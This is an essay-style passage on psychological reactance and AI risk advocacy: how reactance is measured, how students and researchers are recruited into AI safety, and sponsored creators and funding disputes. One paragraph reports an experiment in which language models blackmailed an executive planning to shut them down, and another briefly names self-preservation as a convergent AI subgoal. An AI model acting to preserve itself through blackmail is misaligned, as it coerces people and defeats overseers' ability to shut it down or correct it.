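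Rosenberg and Siegel (2018) gave *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory* the subtitle "Do not read this article". A psychologist who had no plans to read it may now want to, just because she was told not to. Most people wouldn't feel this urge, because they don't think of reading journal articles as something they do.

Reactance also varies from person to person. People who strongly dislike rules and want to decide things for themselves tend to see more of a threat in the same message.

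Noticing persuasive intent may be enough to set off reactance, because someone who wants to change your opinion could be threatening your freedom to keep it. Reynolds-Tylus describes an experiment in which undergraduates watched either a drama about teenage pregnancy or a programme on the same subject without a story. Viewers who perceived more persuasive intent showed more reactance, and those who showed more reactance had weaker intentions to practise safer sex, both immediately and two weeks later. These links are correlations, so viewers who disliked what they watched may have gone looking for an agenda in it.

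### Measuring reactance

For decades, researchers had no direct measure of reactance, and Brehm doubted that there could be one. When a message failed, many cited reactance as the cause, although the failure was often their only evidence that anyone had felt it.

In 2005 the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen tested four ways of measuring reactance, using messages about flossing and alcohol that threatened the reader's freedom to varying degrees. The four treated reactance as only negative thoughts that argue against the message, as only anger, as both with separate effects on persuasion, or as both intertwined in a single state. The intertwined version fitted the data best for both topics, with anger and negative thoughts contributing about equally. Stephen Rains's 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 participants supported the same version.

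In Dillard and Shen's method, participants rate from 0 to 4 how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them feel. They also write down what they were thinking as they read it. Research assistants split these responses into separate thoughts, remove feelings and anything irrelevant, and sort the rest as supportive, neutral or negative. The anger ratings and the number of negative thoughts together measure reactance.

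Some thoughts are hard to classify, such as "Is this claim true?", which could come from a hostile reader or a careful one. A listener who finds a real gap in an argument about AI also has a negative thought, so she would score higher for reactance even if she was enjoying herself. Researchers can guard against this by first asking people whether the message threatened their freedom, for example whether it "tried to make a decision for me". People who were annoyed only by something else, such as the typeface, can then answer no.

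Even an accurate measure of anger and negative thoughts doesn't establish that people want to regain a freedom. In *Rebels for a Reason*, Schumpe and Leander (2025) point out that the motivation behind reactance is still largely assumed. This matters more to an AI risk organiser who wants to stop annoying audiences than to one who only wants to know whether a talk annoyed them. Giving people a choice should help if they are defending a freedom, but it may do little if they simply think the argument is bad.

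### How much commanding language costs

Many experiments on reactance compare two versions of a message, one of which uses commanding ("freedom-threatening") language such as "you must" or "there is no choice". Li and Shi (2025), in *Message effects on psychological reactance*, combined 33 studies from 2005 to 2024, with 146 effect sizes. Commanding language produced more reactance than milder language (*r* = .20). The effect was .21 for anger alone and .17 for negative thoughts.

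Reactance was almost the same whether a message stressed the benefits of following its advice or the harm from ignoring it (*r* = −.02). This is mildly encouraging for people who want to warn about AI, because it suggests that talking about a bad outcome doesn't in itself make an audience feel pushed around. But the comparison included only 12 effect sizes, and few health messages describe a harm as large as extinction.

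*Ditch the directives*, an article from the researchers' own university, Hong Kong Baptist University, reports that people reacted more strongly to text alone than to richer formats such as video, and more strongly when the message concerned a habit. It also claims that forceful language drives people to do the exact opposite of what a campaign promotes. But the correlations show only that angrier people were less persuaded, which could be true even if all of them moved slightly in the intended direction.

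*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants in total. It examined the links between commanding language and a sense of threat, between threat and reactance, and between reactance and persuasion. The results generally fitted the theory but differed a lot between studies, partly by participants' age and gender. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) describes the link between reactance and persuasion as consistent but fairly weak. The number of commanding features in a message also didn't predict how strongly people reacted, so cutting two of the four "musts" from a talk may not help.

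Ma and colleagues left out messages about helping other people, such as those on organ donation, to keep the motives in their studies similar. Their findings may therefore not apply to AI risk outreach, since writing to a representative about a danger to everyone is probably more like registering as an organ donor than like giving up smoking.

### A rough calculation

Li and Shi also calculated how reactance goes with persuasion. The correlation is −.23 for anger and −.18 for negative thoughts. Multiplying the links in each chain gives a rough estimate of how much persuasion commanding language costs by provoking reactance:

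- Through anger: .21 × −.23 ≈ −.05
- Through negative thoughts: .17 × −.18 ≈ −.03

Adding the two would give about −.08, but angry people also tend to have negative thoughts, so the sum probably counts some of the effect twice.

An *r* of −.05 is equivalent to a *d* of about −0.10. On the scale used for the invented talk, which has a standard deviation of 20, that is a loss of about 2 points. This is small by the usual rule of thumb but large compared with the 3 points by which the talk raised concern. If the talk as described used mild language, a commanding version might raise concern by only 1 point.

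The calculation assumes that commanding language affects persuasion only through reactance. Commanding language could also aid persuasion by making clear what the speaker wants people to do, or reduce it further by making her seem arrogant. The calculation also assumes that reactance makes people harder to persuade, but people who disagreed from the start may be both angrier and harder to persuade, in which case the true effect of reactance is smaller than calculated.

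Multiplying averages also ignores differences between listeners. Suppose commanding language has no effect on half the audience, while for the other half both links in the anger chain are about twice as strong as average, at .40 and −.46. The effect would be about −.18 for that half and −.09 on average across everyone, nearly double the first estimate. An audience where a few AI researchers feel threatened and everyone else is indifferent might look similar.

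Anger is also too weak a link to explain the effect of warnings. A warning after the message has an average effect of *d* = −0.38, equivalent to an *r* of about −.19. For anger to account for all of this at Li and Shi's rate of −.23, warnings would have to raise anger by an *r* of about .8, four times as much as commanding language does. This check is rough because the warning studies and the reactance studies differ in many ways, but it favours the view that warned people mostly argue back. The lack of any noticeable rise in anger in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment also favours that view.

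### Which freedoms AI risk messages threaten

An AI researcher who hears that nobody should build more capable systems may see a threat to her freedom to choose her work. She exercises that freedom every day and it probably matters a great deal to her, so she is likely to feel reactance under Brehm's theory. She could restore her freedom by returning to work with more conviction, or by deciding that the speaker doesn't understand the field. A student whose career plans are still open has a similar freedom at stake when a recruiter tells him that AI safety is the only responsible choice.

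Someone who relies on a chatbot at work may hear a call to stop AI development as a plan to take the chatbot away. This could be a misunderstanding, since the ban ControlAI wants, for example, need not affect the chatbots people already use. But reactance depends on the freedom people think is under threat, so a speaker who says "stop AI" when she means something narrower may provoke users needlessly.

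Timing could matter too. Schumpe and Leander cite research in which people reacted more strongly just before a restriction took effect than afterwards. They connect this with a later theory by Brehm, which implies that reactance is weakest when a freedom is barely threatened or already impossible to exercise. If the same is true of AI, campaigners for a ban may face more resistance while legislators are debating it than after it takes effect.

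A speaker can threaten listeners' freedom to disagree without giving any orders, for instance by saying that a claim is "impossible to deny", a phrase that experimenters have used to provoke reactance. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves no room for doubt, so some people may feel that the question has been decided for them, while others may just find it arresting. Reminding people that the choice is theirs has reduced the sense of threat in some health experiments but not in others.

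Many people have no freedom at stake in what AI risk campaigners propose. Suppose a retired teacher who doesn't use AI hears that companies must stop building more powerful systems. She never thought she was free to build one, and under Brehm's theory nobody can threaten a freedom she doesn't believe she has. The command is also addressed to companies rather than to her. In most health experiments, the commands are about the reader's own behaviour, so the average of .20 may be too high for a campaign that asks the public to support rules for companies. But if the speaker adds that the teacher must ring her representative tonight, that command does apply to her, and she may well resent it.

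The teacher could remain unconvinced without feeling any reactance. She might find the forecast far-fetched, or suspect that the speaker is paid to be alarming. If researchers asked her to write down her thoughts, they would count both as negative. They could then mistake her doubts for reactance unless they also asked whether she felt that someone had threatened her freedom.

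## Recruiting students and researchers to AI safety

In most of the experiments on warnings and reactance, people received one message and had no further contact with the speaker. A student who joins an AI safety group may spend months with its organisers, in discussion groups, private meetings and weekends away. The student has more chances to notice an attempt to recruit, but also more time to find out whether the organisers are honest and whether their arguments hold up. The evidence on how this turns out is mostly organisers' descriptions of their own work and complaints from people who disliked it, plus a few small studies of AI researchers.

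### From a reading group to a career

Student groups often start newcomers on an introductory fellowship, usually a weekly discussion of set readings. Members who like it can go on to one-to-one meetings, a retreat, a research programme and eventually a job.

In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya Bergal (2026) collects several people's accounts of how they came to work on AI safety. Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. One of the people, Adam, already thought that superintelligent AI would be dangerous but didn't expect it in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined an AI safety reading group, where he made most of his close friends. As language models improved, he came to see the problem as urgent. At a retreat he met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. He then applied to a training programme, took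 time off from his degree and went to work at Redwood.

None of this seems to have bothered Adam, and he may have been right about the people and the problem. But friendship makes a group harder to judge from inside. A member who has made most of his friends in the group and then starts to doubt the argument for AI risk has a reason to keep quiet that a stranger at a public talk doesn't.

Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, announced a project to find students who could start AI safety groups, since only 37 of the top 100 American universities had one. They search LinkedIn, Reddit and online chat communities, and ask readers to refer students they know. On a short call with each candidate, they look for "mission alignment", knowledge of AI safety, initiative and free time. It is reasonable to want founders who believe in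 the group, but this means that the person who answers sceptical questions at the first meeting may have been chosen partly for not being sceptical.

Founders can then apply for support from Kairos, an organisation that has worked since 2024 to bring people into AI safety. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced that Kairos would take over from Open Philanthropy in funding AI safety student organisers. *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship* offers organisers a mentor, money for expenses such as computing, speakers and pizza, and stipends for graduate students. Mentors on Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* hold an hour-long call with an organiser each week for three weeks, then keep in regular touch.

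These programmes are growing quickly. In 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $50 million to Kairos for two years of work, according to the announcement *Kairos has raised $50M to build talent infrastructure for AI safety*. Pathfinder had grown from 15 organisers per semester to more than 100. SPAR, a remote research programme that Kairos also runs, received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Many applicants said recent news about AI had prompted their interest. If more people are already worried when they arrive, organisers have less to gain from pressuring those who are undecided.

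Kairos also planned six in-person workshops between June and November 2026, each for about 30 people. Its staff think workshops are the best way they know to get people who have already heard about AI safety to switch to it full-time. Other organisations give career advice, and 80,000 Hours is the best known of these. Coefficient Giving awarded about $13 million to 28 organisations in its first open call for careers work.

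### What organisers and funders count

The usual measure of success is how many people end up working in the field. Kairos identified around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. An AI agent searched for former participants' jobs, and staff then checked each one. Kairos says it is hard to tell how many would have taken such jobs anyway, but credits its programmes with a large share. Many of the 80 had no contact with any other AI safety programme. Participants also fill in surveys before and after the programmes.

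In 2023, Bergal's team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed fairly likely to, which four influences had mattered most to their careers. University groups were the most common answer, named by 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours, named by 20%. 60% named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. Coefficient Giving's careers staff also use a modelled social return on investment to assess grants.

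These numbers are good evidence that recruitment can change careers. They don't measure how many people it puts off, because the survey covered people who had stayed or looked likely to. Programmes that produced eighty hires could have annoyed nobody or thousands of people. Bergal accepts that outreach can alienate people who would otherwise have sympathised, but gives a personal best guess that the good has substantially outweighed the harm. To check this, a funder would have to track down people who came to one meeting and never returned.

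Kairos also treats speed as a sign of success. It estimates that its most promising participants now start doing useful work after about five to nine months, down from an earlier estimate of one to three years. It also reports that more people are making risky moves, such as dropping out of university. Staff who expect dangerous AI to arrive soon have an obvious reason to welcome these changes. A student who hears about them at a first meeting may be excited, or may wonder whether the staff would approve if she took a year to think.

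### What put newcomers off

The best-known complaint about student recruitment comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people now in AI safety came through it. Hawking (2022) argued in *Bad omens in current community building* that the movement's student groups were driving away some of the people they most needed.

Hawking had known about effective altruism for years before university, but avoided the local group after seeing it advertise walks with a committee member for career advice. Every society was trying to seem friendly, but this one seemed to be trying too hard. Hawking also objected to organisers reading their introductions from a script and keeping details of private conversations in a customer database without asking. One friend said he would "run far" from almost any group that tried to recruit him with someone else's script.

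A script by itself may be a weak sign of persuasive intent. Hawking's friend was imagining a scripted speech meant to make him join, and he might not mind a lecturer who reads from notes.

Another friend joined an introductory fellowship whose organisers invited criticism in the opening session. When he offered some, they thanked him but didn't give a satisfying answer, then built on the claims he had disputed. He later described something else as "too EA", meaning that it seemed to offer a free choice while pushing people in one direction. His response could have been reactance, or he could just have wanted an answer to his criticism.

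Hawking suspected that careful sceptics leave first, and imagined two newcomers to explain why. Alice has met plenty of people with clever arguments for strange ideas, and wants her objections answered before she goes further. Bob doesn't have much idea of what to do with his life and is relieved to hear what matters. An organiser who has to show more "highly engaged" members by the end of the year will probably spend the afternoon with Bob. Alice stops coming and has no reason to explain herself, so the organiser never finds out why.

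All this comes from one person and a few friends, so it can show that these reactions happen but not how often. An organiser in Cambridge replied with a rough count from a freshers' fair that 2,000 to 3,000 students passed through. People at a stall near the effective altruism one had overheard about ten groups of three calling effective altruism a cult. That is between 1% and 1.5% of the students, but it leaves out anyone who thought the same but didn't say it, and nobody counted the people who liked the effective altruism stall.

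James, an organiser at the Global Challenges Project, which ran workshops for students, agreed with Hawking's advice but had a different explanation. He said that student leaders are short of time and find it easier to talk to people who already agree. If so, changing how funders measure success wouldn't help Alice much, but giving organisers more time might. Sceptics should be more likely to leave groups whose funders count committed members if Hawking is right, and groups with overworked leaders if James is. James also told organisers that it wasn't their job to make anyone join, and warned that hurried outreach leads to sloppy reasoning or even deceit.

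Similar warnings soon appeared in advice to organisers. *Potential pitfalls in university EA community building*, based on a talk at a 2023 conference, cautions that groups turn away talented people when they are too zealous, too open or too exclusive. James had also wanted more single-cause groups, so that people could take part without adopting a whole philosophy. Many AI safety groups now work this way, with support from Kairos, which has also taken over the Global Challenges Project's workshops. It isn't clear that the criticism caused any of this. Open Philanthropy attributed its handover to Kairos partly to a general wish to move small grants programmes elsewhere.

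Kairos's approach to record-keeping differs more clearly from the practice Hawking described. It is piloting Talent Commons, a "consent-first" database in which organisations share information about job applicants and people who have taken part in their programmes. Candidates can see everything in their own profiles, add to it or opt out, which addresses the complaint about secret records. But a newcomer may still be put off when she discovers that several organisations can look her up, even though she agreed to it on a form.

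Other critics worry more about the people who stay. Newcomers at a retreat can hear confident claims for days without time to check them, and may come home convinced partly because everyone else was. *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, a later post about the Centre for Effective Altruism, argues that selection effects, incentives and recruitment methods increasingly explain agreement within the movement. Selection can greatly increase agreement even if nobody at the retreat changes their mind.

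### Agreement without persuasion

Suppose that 100 newcomers come to a first meeting, and 20 of them are sceptics. If 10% of the sceptics and 40% of the others return, the second meeting has two sceptics and 32 others. Sceptics have fallen from 20% of the room to about 6%, so the group looks more unanimous even though the organisers haven't persuaded anybody.

At the first meeting there was one sceptic for every four others. Sceptics were a quarter as likely as the others to return, so at the second meeting there was one for every 16. If people accepted an invitation to a retreat at the same rates, there would be one for every 64. Only about 13 people would go, so there would probably be no sceptics.

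Selection can also distort survey results. If the sceptics rate their concern about AI at 30 out of 100 and the others rate theirs at 60, average concern is 54 at the first meeting and about 58 at the second. An organiser comparing the averages would see a 4-point gain, larger than the 3-point gain in the earlier example of a talk that changed minds. Matching each person's answers, as Kestin and Soares did, avoids this problem but can't recover the views of people who left.

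People at the second meeting may take the agreement around them as evidence that the argument is strong. Some of them will run the group next year and may struggle to imagine a reasonable objection. Hawking worried that losing a few critically minded people from each group would add up across the movement.

However, any group that asks for commitment selects its members. People who don't like singing leave choirs, and people who think AI poses little danger have little reason to keep attending an AI safety group. Even a patient, honest group might keep only two of its 20 sceptics. But a group that offers to help newcomers work out whether AI is dangerous has more need of sceptics than a choir has of people who dislike singing.

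To show that recruitment methods do harm, researchers would need to compare methods. They could randomly choose some student groups to drop any scripts, follow-up messages and personal records from their first meetings, and see whether sceptics came back more often than in the other groups. To have a good chance of telling a 20% return rate from a 10% one, they would need roughly 200 sceptics under each approach, and more if people in the same group tend to behave alike. If a fifth of newcomers are sceptics, that means at least 2,000 newcomers in total. Few student societies could manage this alone, but the groups that Kairos supports might together.

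Researchers couldn't tell from return rates whether the people who left were careful thinkers or just uninterested. They could ask every newcomer to write the best argument on each side, and have strangers grade the answers without knowing who returned. If people with high marks left more often than equally sceptical people with low marks, Hawking's worry would look justified. Somebody outside the group could also contact the people who left six months later and ask whether they now trust AI safety researchers less.

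### How AI researchers have reacted

Recruiters also want people who already work in machine learning (ML), the branch of AI behind today's systems. In February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates presented arguments about AI risk and asked the researchers what they thought. The *AI Risk Discussions* website has transcripts of 83 of the interviews.

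In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates reports that 82 of the 86 researchers contacted five to six months after their interviews replied. Among them, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new at work. None of that 15% had said during the interview that they were interested in AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Gates didn't ask everyone about their interest, but an organiser who followed up only with the keenest people would apparently have missed the ones who acted.

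In the follow-up, researchers weren't asked which way their beliefs had moved, so one who came away thinking the worries were silly could truthfully have answered yes. The interviewer also sent the follow-up email, which may have encouraged polite answers, and there was no comparison group.

Researchers at higher-ranked universities tended to be more sympathetic to the arguments (a rank correlation of about .37 among 67 people). This is some evidence that the arguments themselves don't repel able people. It is weaker evidence about recruitment-style outreach, because Gates asked for an hour's conversation rather than a change of career.

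In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked roughly 28 researchers who had published at leading ML conferences to rate eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers scored each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Their favourite was *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts by the ML researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Their least favourite was *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. They generally preferred technical pieces by ML researchers, and some complained about philosophical approaches, speculation, and too much emphasis on fear or existential risk.

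Liking a piece is different from finding it convincing. Commenters on the LessWrong version of the study pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and don't explicitly claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Researchers may have liked them because there was less to disagree with. But a talk by Gates that discussed existential risk at length had an average liking score of 5.4, against Steinhardt's 5.7, a difference that could easily be chance. Gates's talk was about the opinions of other ML researchers, so perhaps researchers mind the subject less when they hear about it from their peers. One commenter suggested testing this by swapping the authors' names.

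The commenters also disagreed about what to do with the results. One thought it might help to start with uncontroversial ideas and let researchers think through the implications themselves. Another found this alarming and wanted people to choose arguments because they are true, not because they persuade. The approach also carries a practical risk, because a researcher who later learned that someone had picked a mild article to prepare her for a more alarming one might look back on both with suspicion, as the physics student did with the talk.

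Gates thought that participants could easily tell that the people behind the survey supported AI safety work. Since this applied to every participant, the study can't measure how much recognising persuasive intent made the pieces less persuasive. Participants also all went through the pieces in the same order, with Carlsmith's talk before the more technical overview of research directions, and this order may have affected the ratings.

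In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether reading about AI risk changes experts' minds. Field surveyed 111 people with experience of AI research or engineering, about two-thirds of them academics, and randomly assigned each to one of four readings. Three were an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, a warning about powerful technologies in general by Bill Joy, and a description of a dramatic near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a control, was a news article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading.

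On average, participants became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and the different readings had similar effects. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per version. With groups that small, the difference between two readings' effects would have to reach a *d* of about 0.6 to be statistically significant. Field could easily have missed a modest gain or boomerang effect.

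Some of the written comments were hostile. One participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", which suggests that they noticed a technique as well as a lack of evidence. Another objected to forecasts that just extend a line on a graph, a criticism of the argument that would apply even if the writer had no wish to persuade. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part, and researchers who find the subject irritating were probably less likely to reply, so the sample may resemble the second meeting more than the first.

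Field also found that 63% of participants had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew little more than the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. People who knew it better were somewhat less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (*r* = −.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, in which case better teaching would help. But people who aren't worried have little reason to read about AI safety, and some sceptics may have tried a reading group and left before it reached instrumental convergence.

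*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a LessWrong post from early 2025, claims that nearly all ML researchers who care about the question have already made up their minds, so more papers and demonstrations won't persuade them. A commenter replied that researchers revise their views all the time, and that better evidence should come as AI systems get closer to the ones people worry about. Field's results only weakly support the post's claim, since one short reading may not persuade even open-minded people. The surge in applications to SPAR suggests that events can still change people's interest in AI risk, though many of those applicants are early in their careers and may never have held a firm view.

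## Paid creators, funders and accusations of hidden motives

A student at an AI safety retreat can ask the organisers who is paying for it, but someone watching a video about AI may not find out who funded it unless it has a label or the host mentions it. Groups on both sides of the argument over AI now pay online creators, and each side accuses the other of buying opinions. Even a false accusation can hurt AI risk outreach, because listeners who suspect a hidden motive may stop believing the speaker.

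### What a sponsorship label does

A label such as "paid partnership" could hurt a creator by revealing persuasive intent, or help by making the creator look honest. The meta-analysis by Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues found that disclosing sponsorship lowered credibility on average, but results for online influencers are mixed. In *Influencer marketing effectiveness*, Pan, Blut and colleagues (2024) cite some studies in which obvious labels put people off a product and others that suggest the opposite. They expected labels to help, since viewers may reward openness.

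Pan and colleagues combined 1,531 effect sizes from 251 papers on influencer marketing. Viewers' attitudes and engagement with posts depended most on how strongly they identified with the influencer. Informative or enjoyable posts had more effect on whether people intended to buy, while actual purchases depended most on how the influencer communicated with followers. Each effect came partly from viewers' awareness of the attempt to persuade them and how credible they found the influencer. The effects also varied with the platform and the product.

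If the same is true of AI, a campaign group that hires a creator is mostly paying for viewers' attachment to that person. It's hard to guess how attached viewers would react if they learned of a hidden payment. They might feel betrayed, or they might make excuses for the creator that they would never make for a campaign group.

Some research that Pan and colleagues review suggests that posts about AI risk could arouse more suspicion than posts about shoes. People are more alert to persuasion when a post doesn't fit their reasons for using a platform, so someone who follows a creator for romance novels may wonder why the creator has made a video about rogue AI. People are also more sceptical about products they need detailed information to judge, and superintelligence takes more explaining than most products. However, none of these studies showed people a video about AI risk.

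### When hiding a sponsor pays

Suppose a group is deciding whether to label a video it has paid for. Hiding the payment leaves viewers' concern about AI 2 points higher than a label would, but if viewers find out, their concern then falls by 10 points. If the chance of exposure is *q*, hiding changes average concern by 2 − 10*q* points compared with labeling. Hiding therefore lowers average concern once the chance of exposure passes 20%.

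The more creators a group hires, the more likely it is that at least one will reveal the campaign, even if each is unlikely to talk. If each of 11 creators has an independent 2% chance of revealing the whole campaign, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹¹, or 19.9%. A twelfth creator raises it to 21.5%. Creators who turn the offer down can also talk, so the group should include everyone it approaches in this estimate.

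Some of the loss may also fall on other organisations that warn about AI. If half of the 10 points does, a group that cares only about its own results will count 5 points and keep hiding its payments until the chance of exposure reaches 40%. Between 20% and 40%, the group gains by hiding them while the rest of the field loses.

All these numbers are invented. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment is a rough comparison, since revealing the secret instructions led to a drop of nearly 7 points. But viewers have often followed a creator for years, and none of the participants had that history with the chatbot.

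### Creators paid to warn about AI

ControlAI sponsored an episode of the YouTube channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Hank Green, whose channel it is, said he wanted to show viewers a variety of opinions about AI, and he had interviewed critics of the industry's hype on his personal channel without a sponsor. He leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", so ControlAI had sponsored a popular host who doesn't share its main conclusion. His disagreement will reassure some viewers and make others wonder why he presented the argument.

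A writer at fromjason.xyz objected that ControlAI had funded the video and that Green then recommended ControlAI at the end of it. The writer distinguished this from sponsoring a video that the creator would have made anyway. When a mattress company sponsors a physics video, viewers can discount the part about mattresses and keep the physics, but they can't do this when the sponsor's opinion is the subject of the lesson. Viewers can learn from a label that the sponsor paid, but not how much it shaped the script.

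The Frame Fellowship attaches conditions to its support more openly. It backs experienced creators for eight weeks and requires them to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society. They can cover catastrophe or workplace automation, so a fellow could meet the quota without mentioning extinction. Janet Oganah, one of about a dozen fellows who met in Berkeley, mostly posts about AI and jobs. A required subject leaves creators more freedom than a script does, but those who want another grant may still guess which videos the funders would like.

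At the fellowship's closing event, the YouTuber Drew Spartz explained how he had rescued an unpopular video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail. He changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in the company's paper, and the video then got 10 million views. Spartz also said that stories about AI disasters evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". A viewer who had found the video gripping might re-examine it after hearing this, much as the physics student did with the talk.

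*谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (roughly, "Who is making us anxious about AI", 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes what such videos tend to leave out. In the 2025 experiment, a model working for an invented company learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Two of the 16 models blackmailed him in 96% of runs. But the researchers had deliberately blocked almost every legitimate alternative, and when they removed both the threat and any conflict between the model's goals and the company's, none of the models resorted to blackmail. Anthropic also wrote at the time that it had not seen such behaviour in real use. A video that reports the 96% figure accurately but omits these details can mislead people, regardless of who paid for it.

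The Future of Life Institute (FLI) uses a recruitment page to find construction workers, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans for Protect What's Human, its campaign of up to $8 million. Recruits can have a following of any size. They draft, revise and post videos within a common framework and are paid after 10 to 15 working days. FLI also budgeted $1.2 million of the campaign for local television, streaming services and social media in North Carolina alone. Huxiu describes adverts that show farmers, carpenters and young parents, and almost no technology. FLI has separately funded 30 projects through a digital media accelerator, on which it planned to spend $100,000 a month.

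FLI's recruitment page is public, but a person who comes across one teacher's video probably hasn't seen it. The teacher may believe every word, but would still seem less spontaneous if viewers knew that the campaign had been looking for teachers. The Center for AI Safety was similarly open in June 2026 when it advertised for a social media manager who would contact creators and "build the amplifier network". The phrase was meant for job applicants, but critics can easily quote it.

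FLI's announcement also quotes Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with an AI chatbot. Huxiu objects that the campaign uses a family's tragedy to gain political influence, though it doesn't doubt her grief. Garcia had been suing AI companies and testifying to Congress, so she was clearly pursuing a cause of her own. But viewers could fairly ask how much her son's case has to do with the rules for advanced AI that FLI wants.

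### The offer that Sabine Hossenfelder turned down

On 5 September 2026, the German physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder released a video saying that someone had offered her money to tell viewers AI would kill them. According to Huxiu, a lobbying organisation that would not name its funder offered her a high fee to read a finished script. The script specified which papers to cite, which warnings to repeat and how frightened she should look. She refused, and said that other people pay for the opposite message and that creators don't disclose most of these deals.

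Huxiu found no further trace of the money. 4 gravitons' *Everybody Who Isn't "Viewers Like You"* (2026), a post on a physics blog, attributes the approach to effective altruists, some of whom fund educational videos about AI risk. Both accounts could be true if an effective altruist funded the organisation, but neither cites a contract or a message. The only evidence about the script is therefore Hossenfelder's word, and her refusal gives no reason to doubt it.

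The blog defends the offer but says it went to the wrong person. Foundations have long paid for children's television, and nobody minds, because the presenters teach things that others have already established. Hossenfelder's viewers come for her judgement of whether an idea is nonsense, and they couldn't trust that judgement if a sponsor had paid for the conclusion. Many other YouTubers are mainly educators and could take such a grant without letting anybody down.

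This distinction is helpful, but AI risk doesn't fit easily on the educational side of it. Donors to children's television can fund lessons on the alphabet without controversy, whereas researchers still disagree about whether AI could kill everyone. A sponsored educator who presents that risk as established is therefore also making a judgement. An educator who explained the disagreement would be closer to what the blog describes.

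Hossenfelder refused the money, but her video still exposed the offer. The video came out three days before a much more widely seen warning about AI.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI. He said that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe within ten years at more than 10%, but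 called the risk from current models manageable.

The post had over 110 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and more than 150 million by Thursday. Pearl (2026), in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, noted that Coxon had a Wikipedia article within a day. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning had spread when many others had not.

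Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon never said what anyone should do about the danger. This may have left readers anxious with nothing to do about it, but it also meant that the post lacked one of the clearest signs of recruitment, a call to action such as a form to fill in. That may have helped the post spread, though this is a guess.

Coxon told reporters that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This is good evidence that he wasn't making the company sound powerful to raise the value of his own shares, though he may still have wanted attention or to help a cause.

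Critics used the same fact against him, because it showed how briefly he had worked at Anthropic. Huxiu, citing Axios, says he was there for a little over four months. In *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, Tenbarge (2026) says it was about six weeks, or a few months at most, and describes a campaign by billionaires to profit from panic.

Late on Wednesday, Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with Anthropic, replied "Seems like a setup" to a post about Coxon's short stay. He then called the affair a "psyop", arguing that a new account with almost no original posts should not have reached so many people. Tim Sweeney, who runs the games company Epic, thought the wording and the nearly simultaneous press coverage showed signs of manipulation.

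Musk and Sweeney were partly right about the planning. In a CNN interview relayed by Huxiu, Coxon said that he and some friends had edited the wording in a shared document, and that he had asked people to help with the first reposts. He said he had not expected the post to spread as it did. Someone about to accuse two former employers of risking everyone's lives has good reasons to let friends check the draft, so the planning fits a sincere warning as well as a staged one. Evidence that somebody had paid Coxon or told him what to say would change that, but neither Musk nor Sweeney produced any.

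### Who was behind the backlash

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, asked who was accusing people like Coxon of running a paid-for campaign. The article appeared in Model Republic, whose website links to the accounts of The Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on AI companies' conduct. Johnston therefore has a side in the argument, but he concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to draw public attention to AI risk.

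He used targeted keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts that were pushing the accusations. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", attacking METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and arguing that existing liability law makes new rules unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time, and all became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned.

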